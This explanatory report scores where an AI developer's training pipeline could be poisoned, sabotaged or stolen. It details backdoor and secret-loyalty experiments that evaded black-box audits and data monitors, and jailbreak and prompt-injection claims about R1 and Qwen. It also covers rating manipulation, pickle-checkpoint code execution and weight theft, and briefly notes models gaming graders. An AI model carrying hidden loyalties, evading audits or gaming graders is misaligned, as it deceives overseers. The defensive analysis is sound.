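Contaminating a food tank twice as large takes about twice as much contaminant, which is why the bulk delivery in FDA's breaded-morsel example scored 1 for the attacker's chance of success. That reasoning fails for web text if an attack takes a nearly constant number of documents, because a bigger dataset then gives the attacker more places to put the text without increasing the amount needed. An assessor who applied it anyway would give web collection a 1 too, on the grounds that no attacker can write a meaningful share of 20 trillion tokens, and the developer would stop worrying about the one step that is open to the whole world.

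Dilution does still help against general sabotage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted various shares of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative loss, Δ, roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are positive numbers that depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The loss shrinks as the share shrinks, so an attacker who wants to make the whole model worse has to produce more text as the dataset grows. Sabotage and backdoors therefore need separate scores at this step.

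A bigger dataset also makes random inspection less useful. Suppose there are 250 bad documents among one billion, and the team checks one million at random. Each bad document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing in the sample. The chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22, or 22%

If the dataset grows to 10 billion documents and the team still checks one million, the chance that those include a poisoned document falls to about 2.5%. For a 95% chance with the original billion, the team would have to check about 12 million. At ten seconds per document, checking one million would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work, and that person would also have to recognise a poisoned document on sight.

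Software can check every document, and a developer can discard a suspicious page without proof that it is poisoned. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents would remove one million pages out of a billion, a loss the developer would hardly notice. Catching the poisoned documents is harder. To cut 250 of them to 100, which was too few to work in Souly and colleagues' experiment, the detector would have to find 60% of them without knowing what they look like.

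### Did public code repositories compromise DeepSeek R1?

The most prominent claim of a real attack through training data concerns R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) reported that a prompt mentioning Pliny's online name could switch off R1's safeguards, even without a live internet connection. Pliny kept a public code repository of jailbreaks for more than 25 models, and the two concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on it. Pliny's posts had a similar effect on Grok 4.

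Banerjee and Aarne present the case as a successful backdoor, but they cite only this post, whose co-author owns the repository. The post's evidence about what was in the training data is the model's behaviour. It includes no confirmation from DeepSeek and no comparison with a model trained without the repository. DeepSeek may well have collected the repository, since developers routinely train on public code. But R1 could also have learned Pliny's reputation from discussions elsewhere on the web and responded in keeping with it.

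A similar trick worked on Qwen, another Chinese model, and some observers again suspected poisoned training data. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, told the technology news site The Stack that he thought the model had instead used its search tool to find Pliny's repository and followed what it read there. This kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, needs no access to training data. It wouldn't explain R1's behaviour if that model really was offline, but the Qwen case shows how easily outsiders can mistake one attack for the other. The R1 case is a plausible example of text from the public web affecting a commercial model, but it isn't good evidence that someone can do this on purpose, or of how often it would work.

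### Would a real attacker bother?

Banerjee and Aarne call pre-training poisoning a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker can't control whether the text survives filtering, enters the run or has the intended effect. It is also slow; Figueroa and Pliny cite an estimate that planted text takes about six months to show up in a model's behaviour. An attacker who can already put text in front of an AI agent may do better to inject instructions directly and get a result the same day. A backdoor triggered by a rare string requires that access anyway, so poisoning may add little. The naturally occurring trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiment is more worrying because the victim supplies it, so the attacker doesn't need that access.

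These objections apply most to criminals, who want a quick return, and less to an intelligence service that can wait years and tolerate many failures. Such a service doesn't need to know which developer will use the text, since many developers train on the same public archives, though those archives also preserve the evidence. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the text before the defender inspects the data and the model. That advantage depends on the defender inspecting them in time, because, as Graf and colleagues note, repairing a poisoned model may mean retraining it from scratch.

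### Comparing the four steps

The table uses Graf and colleagues' odds to estimate what it would take to place 250 documents in the imaginary developer's final training set. The figures are illustrative. They assume that the team uses everything the filters accept and that a comment works as well as one of Souly and colleagues' documents. The second assumption favours the attacker, because the comments averaged fewer than 40 words and the documents 1,680 tokens.

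| Step | Attacker | Obstacles left | What the attacker must place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Web collection | Anyone who can post comments | Text extraction and filters | About 6,300 comments |
| 2. Bought and licensed data | A supplier's employee | The developer's checks on deliveries | 250 documents, or more if the checks are good |
| 3. Filtering code | A data engineer with a partner outside | Text extraction | About 350 comments |
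| 6. Mixing the data | A data engineer | None | 250 documents |

If a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, the numbers would be about 2,000 times larger for a backdoor as demanding as the one Hu and colleagues planted.

Web collection should get the highest score for access. Filtering and deduplication count as inherent characteristics, because without them the developer would train on spam and duplicates. They can therefore lower the score for the attacker's chance of success, but not to 1, because they do little against varied, well-formatted text. A detector built to find poison is a protection, so it shouldn't lower the score.

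Far fewer people can tamper with bought data, but each of them has a better chance of poisoning the model. The imaginary developer buys this text for its quality, so it filters deliveries lightly and may repeat them in the training mix, as Olmo's developers did with their best web pages. The model would then see each poisoned document several times, although Souly and colleagues' experiments don't show whether repeats work as well as new documents.

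An engineer who can change only the filtering code still needs a partner to supply the text, but could cut the number of comments the partner must place from about 6,300 to about 350.

An inside attacker has the best chance of success at the mixing stage, because documents added there bypass every filter. The 250 documents would take up about 2 megabytes in a dataset of many terabytes, so nobody would notice them from file sizes. To find them, the team would have to compare the list of documents that left the filters with the list that entered the training run.

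## Labelling and post-training data: small inputs with large influence

An attacker who poisons web data has to get it past filters that reject most of their input. Far fewer people can reach post-training data, but it affects how the model behaves more directly. It resembles the juice concentrate in the FDA's guidance, where one small container ends up in many glasses. If the imaginary developer post-trains on 500,000 examples of about 1,000 tokens each, that is one token for every 40,000 in pre-training, yet these examples affect how the assistant answers almost every user.

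Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet post-training data less strictly than web text, because they know outsiders try to poison the web but may underestimate insiders. Banerjee and Aarne also expect post-training attacks to succeed more often, since an insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them.

### How a rating becomes a behaviour

Developers often use labellers' choices between pairs of answers to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores any answer. They then train the main model to produce answers that score highly, so a labeller's choice also affects answers that no labeller saw.

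A common formula for turning comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the scores of answers A and B. If raters prefer A 80% of the time, the gap between the scores is about 1.4. If an attacker reverses 5% of the ratings at random, raters appear to prefer A 77% of the time. The gap shrinks to about 1.2, and the reward model still scores A higher. Reversing ratings at random therefore has little effect unless the attacker reverses many of them.

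An attacker who concentrates on one topic needs to change far fewer ratings. Suppose the developer buys 100,000 comparisons, of which 200 involve a certain company's products. Honest raters choose the critical answer 160 times and the flattering one 40 times. Reversing 61 of the 160 gives the flattering answer a majority of 101 to 99. Those 61 ratings are about 0.06% of the total, and the labelling supervisor in the worked example could change them in an afternoon. These figures are illustrative, and the reward model also learns from the other 99,800 comparisons, which might weaken the effect or spread it to other companies.

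One labeller might manage this too if the topic is specialised. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) describes a supplier that recruits experts in fields from medicine to literature. Fewer people supply ratings in narrower fields, so the team should check what share of the ratings on each topic comes from one person, as well as that person's share of all ratings.

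Outsiders can tamper with a model through user feedback. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attacker who repeatedly coaxes a chatbot into slanted answers and gives them a thumbs-up, so that a developer who trains on these votes gradually shifts the model toward that slant. Honest votes would probably outnumber the attacker's on popular subjects, but the attacker might cast most of the votes on a subject that few people ask about.

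Automatic graders concentrate influence even more. A grader is usually a model that scores answers according to a written guide, and someone who edits one line of the guide can change the score of every answer that line covers without editing individual ratings. The grader may also be vulnerable to poisoning. Bowers and colleagues (2026) needed only 32 poisoned examples to put a backdoor in a constitutional classifier, a model that screens out harmful content, and the damage to its general performance was small enough to go undetected in adversarial testing. Graders do a different job, but developers also train them on fairly small sets of judged examples.

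### The number of examples depends on the goal

Larger models don't seem to be harder to corrupt at this stage. According to Banerjee and Aarne, Bowen and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models and found that larger ones picked up harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones. The imaginary developer can't assume that having a trillion parameters will protect its model from a few bad examples.

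The amount of training data an attacker needs depends heavily on the behaviour they want to plant. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted two behaviours in the same 7-billion-parameter model. The first was a simple backdoor, in which one odd sentence made the model declare its love for a politician. It worked every time after 896 training examples. The second was a secret loyalty to the same politician that had more complicated conditions. It took a training set of about 60,000 conversations and worked about 70% of the time.

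Even the simple backdoor needed far more examples to stay hidden than to work. After about 1,000 examples, the model also responded with a declaration of love to 21% of inputs that lacked the trigger, which ordinary testing would probably reveal. The rate fell to 1% by 16,000 examples.

A labeller at step 4 who writes 20 sample answers a day would need 45 working days to produce 896 examples, more than three years for 16,000 and about 12 years for 60,000. A real attack could need more or fewer examples, because a developer's post-training mix differs from the experiment's. Still, a labeller acting alone seems capable of a crude backdoor at most. A data engineer who can load files at step 5 doesn't have this limit, because models can write the examples. Lamerton and Roger used two publicly available models to write their training conversations.

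### A loyalty that auditors couldn't find

The loyalty experiment used three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The hidden principal was a real politician, unnamed in the paper. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the model was supposed to urge the user on, even towards sabotage or political violence. In every other conversation, it was supposed to behave like an ordinary assistant.

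Lamerton and Roger also included near misses, in which the user expressed no extreme views or a different politician stood to gain, and the model refused. At every model size, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of 200 new conversations that met the conditions and in at most 2.5% of near misses. A 7-billion-parameter version trained without near misses misfired in 22% of conversations without the right conditions and 19% of those about other politicians, mainly ones politically similar to the principal. An attacker who wants a narrow loyalty must therefore supply examples of good behaviour as well as bad, and the good examples look harmless to a reviewer.

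The equal success rates are consistent with Bowen and colleagues' finding about model size. Lamerton and Roger compared models of different sizes only after full training, so a larger model could have learned the loyalty sooner.

Auditors then tested the finished models using only black-box methods, which examine what a model writes without looking at its weights. In one set of tests, they used five scripted techniques, such as asking the model outright about its loyalties or writing the start of a revealing answer for it to continue. They repeated the tests with different amounts of prior knowledge.

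| What the auditors knew | Share of attempts that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The conditions that activate this loyalty | 0% |
| Who the principal is, but not the conditions | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |

Each combination of model, technique and knowledge had only 30 attempts, so any single zero is weak evidence. But the first three rows cover 1,350 attempts on the three main models, and none succeeded. The 17% is five out of 30 attempts at direct questioning of the middle-sized model.

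Petri, an automated tool that holds whole conversations with a model, did no better at these levels. When the auditors gave it both the principal and the conditions, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of the 20 audits of each model. Even that result is hard to interpret, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits before anyone had tampered with it.

Auditing is harder in the experiment than at a real developer in one respect, because developers can also examine their own model's weights. Lamerton and Roger point to earlier work in which simple measurements of a model's internal activity detected other backdoors, and they suggest trying this on loyalties. They also tested their models immediately after planting the loyalty, whereas later rounds of training at a real developer might gradually remove it.

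Diluting the poisoned data did little to weaken its effect. Lamerton and Roger mixed it with ordinary conversations until it made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total, while keeping the total number of poisoned examples used in training at about 48,000. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of suitable conversations, with no clear trend. As with web text, the share of poisoned data seems to matter less than the amount, though they did not vary the amount in this test.

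### Reading the data catches only careless attackers

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger gave an AI monitor 100 random conversations from each diluted mix and asked it to rate how worrying each was. At 12.5% poison, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. The figures were three of five at 6.25% and one of three at 3.125%.

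The samples are too small for the exact percentages to mean much. The monitor also missed many poisoned conversations. It gave its top rating to five in a sample of 100 from the first mix, which should contain 12 or 13. But a developer doesn't have to find every poisoned example, because one is enough to start an investigation. This loyalty was unusually easy to spot in the data because the training conversations encouraged political violence. Examples that praised a company slightly too often would look much less alarming.

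Two recent papers describe attacks that are harder to see. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), an AI judge failed to filter out post-training data that Draganov and colleagues had poisoned, even when they told it exactly how the attack worked and what the resulting behaviour looked like. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, December 2025) showed that a model can infer both a trigger and the behaviour that goes with it from examples that contain neither. Banerjee and Aarne take the two papers as a sign that researchers will keep finding new ways to poison data. Having a reviewer read every example at steps 4 and 5 would therefore stop clumsy attackers, but it would not justify a very low score for an expert attacker's chance of success.

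Altered ratings pose a different problem, because the attacker in the earlier example writes no text and a reversed preference looks like an honest difference of opinion. A developer can find the pattern only by comparing raters with one another or by having someone else rate the same pairs. The imaginary developer can't compare raters, because its contractor doesn't say who gave each rating.

Hidden signals matter most at step 5, where an earlier model writes training text for the new one. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can pass on traits through data that appears unrelated to them, but found no such effect when the two models had different base models. The danger is therefore greatest when the developer uses one version of a model to write training text for another version with the same base. If someone had tampered with the first version, its text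 could look clean and still pass the problem on to the second. The map should record which model produced each batch and which base model it came from. A batch whose origin is unknown should get a higher score than one from a different base.

### Do defenders have an advantage?

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a secret loyalty gives defenders something to look for because it must favour a particular actor, whereas a misaligned goal that arose by accident could favour anything. The paper calls for researchers to build more models with secret loyalties for study, test existing defences on them and find ways to remove a loyalty after training. It also mentions a commercial model, Grok 4, that looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, the head of its developer xAI, before answering some political questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended, so the case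 shows what such a loyalty might look like from outside but does not show that anyone planted one.

Banerjee goes further and argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, for five reasons:

- Defenders can plant the same kind of loyalty in a test model and study the traces it leaves.
- Attackers will probably direct AI researchers to do the work, so a developer can watch the instructions that people give them.
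- Different companies' models are unlikely to share a loyalty, so one company's model can check another's.
- Catching the attacker once may stop that attacker from trying again.
- The list of likely principals is short, at perhaps 25 people of high priority, or 500 to 2,000 including every insider with access to training.

The audit results support the last point only in part. Knowing the principal raised detection above zero. Lamerton and Roger could also distinguish the true principal from four other politicians, but only when the auditors also knew the activating conditions. A developer would therefore have to search combinations of principals and conditions. With 25 principals, 40 possible conditions and 20 audits of each pair, that would take 20,000 audits, or 1.6 million with 2,000 principals. A rich company might afford the smaller search, but the search would fail if nobody had thought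 of the right condition.

Monitoring the instructions given to AI researchers helps guard against tampering by executives and engineers. It would not reveal a labelling supervisor who alters ratings by hand, although that person could probably instil only something simpler than a full loyalty in the model.

Problems at the labelling step threaten the third argument most. Banerjee assumes that one attacker is unlikely to get into every leading company, and says the advantage would shrink if someone could. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all bought training data from the same supplier. Someone who controlled that supplier's output could slant several companies' models in the same direction, and those models might then approve one another's answers. No one has tested whether this could instil a real loyalty. Even so, two models are less independent checks on each other if the same people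 helped train both.

### What thieves took from Mercor

That shared supplier is Mercor. According to its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) to affected contractors, an intruder got in through a compromised software library, had access to some of Mercor's systems from 24 to 30 March 2026 and downloaded data.

Hackers using the name Lapsus$, a well-known extortion gang, then offered for sale the data they claimed to have stolen: a database of more than 200 gigabytes, nearly a terabyte of source code, and three terabytes of video and other material. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers doubted the hackers were linked to the original gang. Meta paused its projects with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI kept working with Mercor while investigating whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's training data.

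Nobody has publicly established how much customer data the thieves got. In June, after an investigation with outside experts, Mercor (2026) called the effect on customer information "very limited", because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. It did not say what information was affected. It also said that all the frontier labs had increased their work with it over the previous few months. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

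According to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, the hackers allegedly asked $1 million for non-exclusive use of the files, while Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. A buyer could save a great deal if the files included much of the contractors' finished work, which gives a rough idea of the motive for theft. However, the low price might mean that the files contained little of that work.

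Post-training data shows what a developer wants its model to become. Sample answers show the standard the developer is aiming for, scoring guides describe it, and the choice of topics hints at the next product. Even a short project description reveals a research priority, as with a Meta project WIRED learned of to teach models to check their answers against several internet sources. Unconfirmed online accounts of the stolen Mercor files describe scoring guides, comparisons between models and settings for automatic graders. A rival could use such material to skip some of the trial and error that went into producing it, but WIRED found it unclear whether the exposed data would meaningfully help a competitor.

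Stolen guides would be useful for tampering too. Someone who knows exactly how reviewers judge an example can write poisoned ones that pass.

An earlier lapse at another supplier, Scale AI, exposed files to both theft and tampering. The company managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in documents that anyone with the link could open, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through ‘Incredibly Janky’ Document*. Business Insider journalists reviewed 85 of them, containing instructions and training data, and outsiders could edit some. A rival could copy an instruction manual to learn how Google wants its answers judged, and an attacker who changed one could slant the work of every labeller who followed it in good faith. There is no sign that anyone made such an edit.

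An attacker may be able to get hired as a labeller instead of breaking in, because suppliers hire on a huge scale. Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers* reports that the privacy group noyb complained to European regulators in October 2026 that Scale's Outlier platform illegally monitors more than 900,000 freelancers. Scale rejects the complaint and says it uses standard tools to verify identities and prevent fraud. Such checks make it harder for one person to pose as many labellers, but they do little to stop a real expert who has taken a bribe.

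The imaginary developer could move the work onto its own platform, as many of Mercor's customers do. It would then hold the logs itself and leave fewer files with the supplier. But labellers have to see the answers to judge them, so they could still photograph the screen. They would also still choose which answer wins.

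## Training code, runs and checkpoints: tampering from inside the system

An attacker who can change the training software, the machines or the saved weights doesn't need to hide anything in the data. These targets fall within steps 7 to 12 on the imaginary developer's map, which run from the training code to the copy of the model that users reach. Outsiders mainly get in through a stolen login or a software package that the developer installs. The other possible attackers are staff, suppliers and AI agents that already have access.

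At each of these steps, a clumsy change tends to reveal itself, while a careful one resembles something that happens all the time.

| Target (step) | Sign of a clumsy change | What a careful change resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Training code and settings (7) | The run crashes | A poor choice of settings |
| Outside libraries (7) | Odd network traffic or busy processors | A routine update |
| Scheduler and machines (8) | Jobs stop | Faulty hardware |
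| Reward and grading code (9) | Nonsense gets top marks | A bad habit the model picked up by itself |
| Saved checkpoints (10) | Prediction errors jump | The original file |
| Evaluation results (11) | Nobody can reproduce the scores | Chance |
| Served copy (12) | The file's fingerprint is wrong | A product update |

### Editing the weights or replacing them

Banerjee and Aarne give direct edits to the weights a low priority because crude ones are easy to detect. If an attacker sets many weights to zero, a developer can detect the change by counting the zeros. If an attacker adds random noise, the loss, which is the model's average prediction error, rises sharply. Developers record each checkpoint's loss on a fixed set of texts, so they can remeasure a suspect file and compare. Suppose the imaginary developer's log gives a loss of 1.95 for a checkpoint and the stored file now gives 2.30.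 The file has changed, though the cause could be a failing disk.

The developer has to keep this log anyway to tell whether training is working. That makes it close to what the FDA calls an inherent characteristic, so assessors can reasonably lower the score for crude edits because of it.

The log is much less useful for detecting a precise edit, because the loss is an average. If an edit raises the loss by 5 on one token in 100,000 and doesn't affect the rest, the average rises by 0.00005, too little for anyone to notice. Smith and Ingram cite Zehavi and colleagues (2023), who altered the weights of face-recognition models so that they failed only for chosen people. Precise edits are therefore possible, although a language model with a trillion parameters may be harder to edit this precisely.

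Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a model swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the real one. Instead of training from scratch, an attacker who can read and write checkpoints could copy one, train it a little further on chosen examples and put it back. Training the secret loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's experiment took about 60,000 conversations, a tiny amount of data compared with pre-training. The replacement's loss and test scores could be very close to the original's.

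A digital fingerprint of the file exposes a swap only if the developer recorded the fingerprint before the swap. Otherwise, the approved record contains the fingerprint of the attacker's model. The imaginary developer is therefore most exposed at the end of step 9, when researchers are still choosing which of dozens of trial versions to treat as the real one. Signing each checkpoint as the software saves it would shorten this period of exposure.

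### Sabotage that looks like bad luck

Large training runs often go wrong even when nobody has tampered with them. MindStudio's *Foundation Model Training Accuracy Debugging Guide* lists the usual symptoms, including sudden spikes in the loss, invalid numerical results, and weaker performance on downstream tasks. The causes can lie in the data, the model, the software or the hardware, and several often interact. An engineer who sees one of these symptoms has good reason to look for an ordinary fault first, and might never suspect a colleague of tampering.

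Slow runs are just as ambiguous. Thousands of chips have to exchange results frequently, so a few slow machines can hold up all the others. Lin, Jiang and colleagues, in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, report that at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, hardware failure did not always explain the delays. Suppose a run uses 1,000 machines, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of pausing at any given training step. The chance that at least one of them pauses is

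1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

A saboteur can therefore slow the whole run by interfering with very few machines. An administrator could do this through the scheduler, the program that allocates chips to jobs, without altering any model or data. They could move a rival team's jobs down the queue or keep assigning them the least reliable machines.

Research experiments are even easier to sabotage, because many of them fail anyway. Suppose 30% of a team's experiments normally succeed and an insider spoils a third of those. Out of 20 experiments, the team can expect four successes instead of six. But an unsabotaged team would have four or fewer about 24% of the time, so the result wouldn't look suspicious. The team could also abandon a good idea because it once seemed to fail, which may do more damage than the lost computing time.

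Banerjee and Aarne consider it "quite plausible" that attackers would plant bugs or inefficiencies to slow AI development, especially in an arms race between the United States and China. But their report leaves out such attacks and concentrates on poisoned data. A developer that based its priorities on the report would need to add this threat.

### The intern at ByteDance

In an internal report in November 2024, ByteDance alleged that Tian Keyu, an intern in its commercial products and technology department, had tampered with code in June and July to disrupt a research team's training jobs, according to Yicai. The company said he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. It dismissed him in August.

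In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that the interference had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost over $10 million. Mo and Goh reported for Reuters that ByteDance called the rumours "seriously exaggerated". It admitted only that he had disrupted a research project of its commercial technology team. In a statement quoted by Futurism, it said that its commercial projects, online business and large models were unaffected. ByteDance had reason to play down the damage, so its statements don't settle how much there was.

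ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. TechNode reports that legal experts thought the claim was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, $1.1 million would buy 550,000 chip-hours, enough to run about 375 chips for two months. It would cover 8,000 chips for less than three days. The size of the claim is therefore much more consistent with a badly disrupted research project than with the rumours.

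Tian repeatedly denied the accusation, blamed another intern and reported the alleged defamation to the police. He has since made a narrower admission, telling an interviewer that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and that this was wrong, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's. Bloomberg had also seen the court's ruling, which ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) for breach of contract, one-sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for, and to forfeit all his wages. News reports don't give the court's reasons, so the award is a poor guide to how much damage he did.

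The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 gives a more serious version in *当年「字节投毒实习生」田柯宇，估值 2 亿美元，要挑战李飞飞做世界模型*, which describes malicious code hidden in a file of weights that Tian's colleagues loaded to continue their training. The code allegedly altered their optimisers, the part of the software that decides how to adjust each weight, so that their models learned in the wrong direction. It also allegedly added random delays. More than 30 researchers supposedly lost a quarter's work. The site gives no source for these details, which go far beyond what Tian has admitted. If they are right, the sabotage produced the same symptoms as bad settings and slow machines.

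According to ByteDance's dates, the interference could have passed for malfunction for up to two months, though it is unclear when anyone first suspected a person. In the imaginary developer's list of attackers, the aggrieved administrator has only days of patience, which should probably be months. The listed penalty for being caught, "career, perhaps prison", also needs reconsidering, because Tian has since raised almost $30 million for a start-up.

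An engineer at another Beijing company did much cruder damage. On 3 September 2024, he logged in to a group of servers that his department had been told to leave and forcibly deleted another department's files. His old login still worked about four weeks after the last notice telling staff to move their data. Maintenance staff noticed the deletion after 17 hours, by which time 89 terabytes were gone and AI training had stopped, according to 星島頭條's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026). Prosecutors concluded that he was making room to run an acquaintance's model on the company's chips. In March 2026, a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison.

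### Checkpoints that can run code

A file of model weights can carry malicious code. Many researchers save their models with pickle, the standard way of storing objects in the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which the computer carries out when someone loads the file. An attacker can add instructions that start any program. The malicious models that investigators found on Hugging Face in 2024 exploited this.

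Other formats have had similar flaws. Smith and Ingram describe how models for Keras, a software library for building neural networks, can include small custom functions stored as code. Newer versions have a safe mode that addresses this, but they still use the old, vulnerable code for files made with older versions. An attacker can therefore get around the protection with an old-style file.

This makes a compromise at step 10 much more serious for the imaginary developer. Anyone who can write to checkpoint storage may be able to run a program on every machine that loads a checkpoint, including those used for post-training and evaluation. From there, they could alter grading code or copy other models. An assessor who considered only what someone could do to the stored weights would score the step too low.

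Safetensors, a safer format developed by Hugging Face, stores only the numbers and a short description of how they are arranged, so the file contains no instructions to run. Many of the most popular public models now use it. Since early 2025, PyTorch has also blocked arbitrary instructions by default when loading a checkpoint. But Smith and Ingram wrote that year that alternative formats were limited and that AI developers cared more about performance than security.

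Their complaint applies better to mid-training checkpoints than to finished models. To resume a run, the software needs other information as well as the weights, such as the optimiser's state and the run's place in the data. Teams often save these checkpoints with pickle because it can store almost any kind of object. Engineers can also switch off PyTorch's protection, and may have to do so to load old files. A developer could therefore release its models in a safe format while still using an unsafe one internally every day.

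### Malicious code in outside libraries

An outsider can get code onto the same machines through a library. The fake PyTorch component of 2022 worked because Python's standard installer preferred the main public package list to PyTorch's own when set to check both. Linux users of the test version were exposed from 25 to 30 December.

In December 2024, attackers hijacked the build process of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library, and added a program that mined cryptocurrency. The build process turns source code into the package that users install, so reading the public source code wouldn't have revealed the miner. The first infected version was available for about 12 hours, and the replacement that the maintainers then released turned out to contain the miner too. Also in 2024, security researchers reported flaws in the build process of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library.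 Smith and Ingram describe how these flaws would have let an attacker publish malicious releases in much the same way.

The compromised library in the Mercor breach of March 2026 was LiteLLM, which lets a program send requests to many companies' models. The malicious versions were public for a few hours at most, but the intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems for almost a week. Removing a bad package stops new infections but does not cancel the passwords it has already stolen, so an attacker can have access for much longer than the package was available.

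These attackers mostly took data or processing power, which leaves traces because mining makes processors run hard and stolen files have to be sent somewhere. A malicious library that altered a training run could avoid both traces by making its changes on the training machines and sending nothing out. The hours or days it took to discover these attacks are therefore a poor guide to how soon a developer would notice a library that tampered with its model. At the imaginary developer, such a library could also alter saved checkpoints.

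### Rewards, test scores and the copy that users get

Tampering with reward code can make training measurements look better, while most other tampering with training makes some measurement worse. Suppose someone edits the program that grades the model's code so that it gives full marks to answers that skip a security check. The model learns to skip the check, its average reward climbs, and the team believes the run is going well. If somebody later notices the missing checks, they may blame the model, because models also find loopholes in graders that nobody has tampered with. The team would have to grade a sample of answers independently to see that the fault was in the grading code.

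At step 11, an attacker can do harm without changing any model. The imaginary developer chooses among dozens of trial versions partly by their test scores, so someone who raises the score of one version may get it released. Small changes are hard to distinguish from chance. If a model answers 70% of the questions on a 500-question test correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02, or 2 percentage points

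An extra point would therefore raise no suspicion, but it could decide between two close candidates. A second evaluator can expose a larger false score by rerunning the test on the same file, but a team in a hurry has little reason to repeat a test that the model passed. Someone who knew about a backdoor could also leave out the one test likely to reveal it, without falsifying any scores.

By step 12, the developer has an approved weights file and can compare fingerprints to catch a swap. But what users see also depends on things outside that file, such as the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation and the filters that block dangerous answers. Someone who controls the deployment software could slant the answers to every user by adding a sentence to those instructions, and the file's fingerprint would still match.

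The developer could undo that change in minutes by restoring the earlier text. Removing a change made to the model during pre-training might mean repeating months of work, and every later checkpoint would be suspect until that was done. The FDA's three scores don't distinguish between these cases. CARVER's older recuperability factor did, so the imaginary developer should record beside each step's score how long a repair would take.

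## Theft of weights and know-how: assets that can be copied without a trace

A developer that finds a tampered model can restore an earlier version, even if that means months of retraining, but it can't undo a theft. Once an outsider has a working copy of the weights, the copy will work for as long as the thief has machines to run it on, even if the company changes its passwords and dismisses the culprit.

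### What changes when the asset is a file

Copying a checkpoint leaves the original in place, with the same size and digital fingerprint, so the fingerprint check that would catch a swapped model at step 12 can't detect the theft. If someone drained 50 gallons from a tank of juice, by contrast, the next stock count would show the loss.

The developer's logs may record the copying, but training software, evaluation machines and servers read whole checkpoints every day, so one more read looks normal. In Ding's case, Google missed about a year of uploads. The developer may instead learn of the theft from an informant, perhaps a colleague of the thief or someone at the company that received the file. The copy may also turn up on a public website or in a rival's product, but a thief who runs the model privately and tells nobody may never be found out.

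A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, and a thief needs little else to use it. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights lists only two other requirements: the computing power to run the model, which it put at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its internal parts), which a thief might be able to work out from the weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, which at RAND's rate would pay for running a stolen model for more than 15 trillion tokens. Both figures are old, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running one explains why theft is attractive.

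The thief can also remove the safeguards. Filters that block dangerous questions run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the stolen weights. The model's tendency to refuse such questions is in the weights, but the thief can weaken it with some further training. The developer can't see what people ask the stolen copy or close the account of someone who misuses it.

A hall of servers running a thousand copies of one model holds no more secrets than a single forgotten evaluation machine. The impact of stealing weights therefore doesn't depend on the size of the installation, whereas in the FDA's scheme a bigger tank usually gets a higher impact score. RAND points out that even if a system's security is otherwise thorough, a thief can take the weights from a less secure copy. The least protected copy therefore largely determines the risk, wherever it is.

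### How long a copy takes

The imaginary developer's checkpoint is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time needed to send it out over a network is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

| What the thief sends | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint (2 terabytes) | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
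| Compressed copy (500 gigabytes) | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
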